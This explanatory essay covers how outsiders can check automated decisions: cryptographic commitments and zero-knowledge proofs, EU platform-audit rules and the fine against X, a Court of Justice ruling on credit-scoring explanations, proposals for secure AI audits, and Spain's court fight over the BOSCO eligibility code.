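Unlike Volkswagen owners, who can have the software read out of their own cars, X's users can't inspect its servers. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes using two cryptographic tools to let an organisation prove that it followed a fixed rule, even to people who never see the rule.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Suppose eight people, numbered 0 to 7, enter a lottery for a single flat. The day before the draw, an official secretly picks a number from 0 to 7, say 5. She attaches a long string of random characters to it, runs both through a standard formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work backwards from it to the 5. Without the random characters, anyone could fingerprint all eight numbers and see which one matched.

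On the day, somebody rolls an eight-sided die in public and gets 6. The rule is to add the two numbers and subtract 8 if the sum is 8 or more (twice if necessary). The sum is 5 + 6 = 11, so person 3 wins. The official then publishes her 5 and the random characters, and anyone can run the formula again to check that she hasn't changed her number since the roll. She couldn't have fixed the result, because she chose her number before the roll. Whoever rolled the die couldn't have fixed it either without knowing her number. She also has to commit to the numbered list of entrants before the roll, or she could make her cousin number 3 afterward.

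This check can catch a rigged draw even when the list of winners looks random. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes the same scheme for picking airline passengers to search. There, keeping the number secret also stops passengers from working out in advance whether guards will search them.

The lottery official can reveal everything afterwards, but a tax office may want to keep secret how it picks returns to inspect, and it can't publish people's incomes. In such cases it can use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If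 the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Cryptographers can construct proofs of this kind about computer programs. The tax office would commit to its rule in advance, and also to each person's data. With every decision it would issue a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that result. Each taxpayer could check the proof about her own return without learning the rule or anybody else's income. All the proofs would refer to the same committed rule, so the office couldn't secretly use a gentler one for people it favored. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* describes an airport that always searches the people on a secret list and picks 5% of everyone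 else at random. A passenger could verify that the guards were right to search her without finding out whether she was on the list.

These proofs show only that the organisation applied the same rule to everyone, and the rule may be unjust. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, in broader social processes, so technical tools can't guarantee that a system is free of it. If police stop Black drivers more often, a program can apply the same rule to everyone's record of stops and still treat Black people worse. A proof also doesn't detect false data. If a clerk types an income of 12,000 as 21,000, the proof for the resulting wrong decision will still be valid.

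Volkswagen's cars would also have passed, because they ran the same program on the road as on the test rollers.

An organisation has to set all this up before it makes its decisions. Producing a zero-knowledge proof also takes far more computing than running the program, which hardly matters for an annual lottery but matters a great deal for a feed that X assembles whenever somebody opens the app. Very few people could check for themselves that such a proof is sound, whereas any voter or applicant can understand the dice.

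### What the EU's platform law opens up

Most platforms will give auditors little beyond outputs unless a law requires more. The European Union's Digital Services Act is the most extensive such law. Its Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language. A user can learn from such an explanation that replies affect a post's ranking, but not whether a reply counts 10 or 27 times as much as a like.

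Article 40 goes further for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a system works, and researchers they have vetted can request internal data to study risks to society, such as harm to elections. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the Act neither mentions source code nor excludes it. They suggest using the 13 dead-ends they found in X's code as a list of things to request. For example, to learn how much a checkmark counts, a researcher could ask for the scores of matched posts with the author's checkmark switched on and off. X could supply those scores without sharing its model.

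A platform can ask the regulator to amend a researcher's request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken the service's security. The platform must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that the blue checkmark deceives users by suggesting that X has verified an account whose owner may only have paid for it. It also found that X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential information, such as who had paid for an advertisement, and that X obstructed researchers who were entitled to study its public data, partly through terms of service that forbid scraping. None of these findings concerned ranking. X has published more of its ranking code than any rival, yet the Commission fined it partly for making output audits harder.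 The Commission has since opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok.

### A refused phone contract

Auditors study whole systems, but a person turned down by a program usually wants to know about her own case. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a dispute in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. European data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrets.

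The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach its result. It also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court had an ordinary customer in mind, not a programmer. It suggested that a company might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If she learns that she would have got the contract with one fewer unpaid bill, she can check whether each bill counted against her was really hers.

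Someone still has to check that the company didn't pick a plausible reason after the fact, as Kroll feared. The legal wording "actually applied" forbids this, but a customer can't detect it. An auditor who could rerun the model with one bill fewer would know within minutes whether it had happened.

The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides case by case how much of it the customer may see. The company can't refuse access just by invoking trade secrets, and a country can't pass a law that generally denies access wherever they are at stake.

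Casper and colleagues propose similar compromises for AI models. Auditors could test a model through a connection that doesn't let them copy it, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish leaks. Casper and colleagues think such measures would make auditors about as safe to trust with a model as the developer's own staff, and point out that rival companies regularly try to hire those staff.

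### The code that decides who gets cheaper electricity

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, and a government computer program called BOSCO determines who is eligible. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release technical specifications and test results, but not the code. These documents were enough for Civio to compare the program with the regulation, and Civio reported that BOSCO rejected people who qualified, including some who received a widow's pension.

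The government argued that releasing the code would infringe its intellectual property and help attackers break into a system that handles personal data. Two courts agreed, but on 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and recognised Civio's right to the code. It held that intellectual property isn't an absolute barrier when the state uses a program to decide on people's rights, and that the public's interest in checking such decisions outweighed the security risk. It also reasoned that publication can make software safer over time, because officials take more care when they expect others to read the code, and outsiders may notice flaws that officials have missed.

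That last argument is only partly right, since the Heartbleed bug sat in public code for two years before anyone reported it. But BOSCO's code has readers with a reason to look for errors. Civio had been asking for the code for seven years and already suspected where the errors were.

BOSCO is also unusually well suited to a code audit. Its rules were not learned from data, and it is supposed to apply a public regulation, so a reader can compare the code with the regulation and look for places where they differ. Civio could have found some of the same errors by submitting test applications, but only for the kinds of household it thought to try, and submitting false applications to a public office would have got it into trouble.

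The same request could easily fail in the United States. Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014) explains that the federal freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets, including those in software they have bought from a company. Some government programs are also more than 30 years old, and the code a journalist obtains may run only on machines that hardly anyone still has.
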